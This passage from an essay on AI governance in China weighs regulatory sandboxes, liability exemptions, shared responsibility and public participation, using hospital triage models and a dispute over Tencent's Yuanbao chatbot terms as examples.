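A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial in which a new product runs under supervision and adapted rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016. Zhang and Pan's Chinese term, 法规试点, refers to a trial of regulations, so they apparently want to test the rule as well as the product. In the hospital, for instance, the trial would show whether the chest-pain rule catches the right patients or sends everyone back to the nurse.

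In *Experimentalist Governance*, Xu (2026) describes a regulatory sandbox in which the supplier and the regulator agree on a plan and a time limit, and the supplier then tests the system before general release. A minor warning sign leads to adjustments, and a serious one ends the trial. Officials use the results to refine the rules, then repeat the process. China already has considerable experience with such trials in other fields. Beijing's first financial technology trials began in December 2019, and within about a year and a half ten places had 93 under way. Luo and Hong, in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, note that Chinese research on sandboxes has mostly focused on finance.

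Hospitals are already trying out AI. Xu reports that a hospital group in Luohu, Shenzhen, uses it to question patients before they see a doctor, assist with diagnosis and write records, while doctors make the final judgement. In tests, a paediatric model from Beijing Children's Hospital and the company Baichuan diagnosed 82 per cent of cases correctly, against an average of 78 per cent for attending physicians. That is impressive, but parents deciding whether to accept the model would also want to know which children it failed to diagnose correctly.

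Xu agrees with Zhang and Pan that the public should take part, but he gives companies the leading role, with government coordinating. He is also franker about why the public rarely participates. People lack the technical knowledge and the channels, and many see no direct benefit, so the results of trials tend to favour stronger parties. Some of his remedies would fit well into Zhang and Pan's framework. He would require participants' informed consent, with written or separate consent for high-risk trials, and let them leave at any stage without giving a reason. He also proposes hearings before a trial, a way to object during it and an outside assessment afterwards to inform the next round. However, an objection would not by itself stop a trial, and in practice a hearing may be no more than the kind held on water prices.

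The exemption from liability is the part of Xu's scheme that a patient would find hardest to accept. A company that has filed its risks, carried out its safety plan and reported openly could avoid responsibility for unexpected technical faults in a validation trial. In a trial of practical use, the exemption would cover only slight harm from the technology's inherent limits, and never serious harm that the company caused deliberately or through gross negligence. Companies may well stay away without some protection. But an injured patient still needs help, and Xu's proposals for faster complaints and easier proof do not settle who pays when the company is exempt.

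Yu and Li (2024), in *Intelligence Social Experiments*, argue that social experiments with AI have the same four responsibility gaps as AI itself. If a hospital's triage model sends a man with a heart attack to the back of the queue, perhaps nobody is at fault seriously enough to be punished (a gap in culpability). The nurse who followed the ranking may be unable to explain it to his family (moral accountability), and the hospital may be unable to explain it to the health authority (public accountability). Perhaps nobody had thought it their job to prevent such errors (active responsibility). Yu and Li propose "meaningful human control" as the remedy. In its usual form, this requires that a system respond to the reasons people care about, and that someone who understands the system can answer for what it does.

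This is a serious problem for Zhang and Pan, whose framework is supposed to strengthen shared responsibility (责任共担). When ten parties share responsibility for a triage rule, each can blame the other nine. Zhang and Pan could reply that shared responsibility can still be clearly divided, and that a group writing the rules in advance is well placed to assign each duty to a named party. The supplier might answer for updates, a senior nurse for overruling bad rankings and the hospital for compensation. *风险、原则与责任* (Ru Peng, Qin Xiaoyang and Su Jun, 2024) takes a similar approach to AI social experiments by tying accountability to specific elements of each experiment.

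### Whether companies would act sooner

The economist Jiang Xiaojuan doubts that general rules can keep up with AI. Jiang (2025), in *分布式AI治理*, observes that various bodies published more than 200 sets of AI principles between 2016 and mid-2022, with little practical effect. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act after proposing it, and ChatGPT came out during that time. She argues that regulators understand particular situations less well than the people in them, and have weaker incentives to act than companies have to build AI.

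Jiang proposes "distributed governance", in which groups that agree on some rules form their own communities and use technical means to check that members comply. Her best example is Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent. In early 2025 its new terms gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable and free right to use whatever people uploaded or generated. Users protested, while the government never commented publicly. By 5 March Tencent had rewritten the terms three times, apologised and left data sharing for product improvement off by default.

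The Yuanbao users had more effect in a week than most public hearings do, without a seat on any committee. But they could read the offending clause and easily switch to another chatbot. A patient in an emergency department cannot see that the model ranks dialect speakers lower, and is in no position to go elsewhere. Jiang accepts that public authority must punish serious abuse, require openness about algorithms and protect people who lose out to AI. For cases like the hospital, Zhang and Pan can reasonably answer that patients also need a say in the rules, because they have no market power.

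### The missing evidence

None of this shows that participation produces better rules. Wang Shuo (2026), in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, counts 7,103 papers on science and technology ethics and related fields in leading Chinese journals up to 2024, about three-fifths of them since 2019. He argues that most of this research is too abstract to guide practice, and he wants more surveys, case studies, analysis of social media and simulated experiments. The criticism applies to Zhang and Pan, because their claims about efficiency and fairness concern results, but the abstract reports no survey, case or trial. Their sandbox could supply some of the missing evidence. If several hospitals tried the same triage model, some with a patient panel that could change the rules and some without, researchers could compare errors, waiting times and complaints.

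Public participation may not make ethics stricter. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and officials and leading scientists condemned him. But Wang reports an analysis of online discussion which found that part of the public thought it more important for China to get ahead in the technology than to follow international ethical standards. A panel with such views might approve the systems that an ethics committee would stop.

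The "boundaries" in Zhang and Pan's framework might exclude some matters, such as experiments without consent, from any vote. That would handle the worst cases, but it would give much of the power to whoever sets the boundaries. Zhang and Pan could also point out that people commenting on a scandal have not had to listen to anyone or defend their view to a person it would harm. Interaction is meant to change that, and a few hospitals could test at fairly low cost whether it does.
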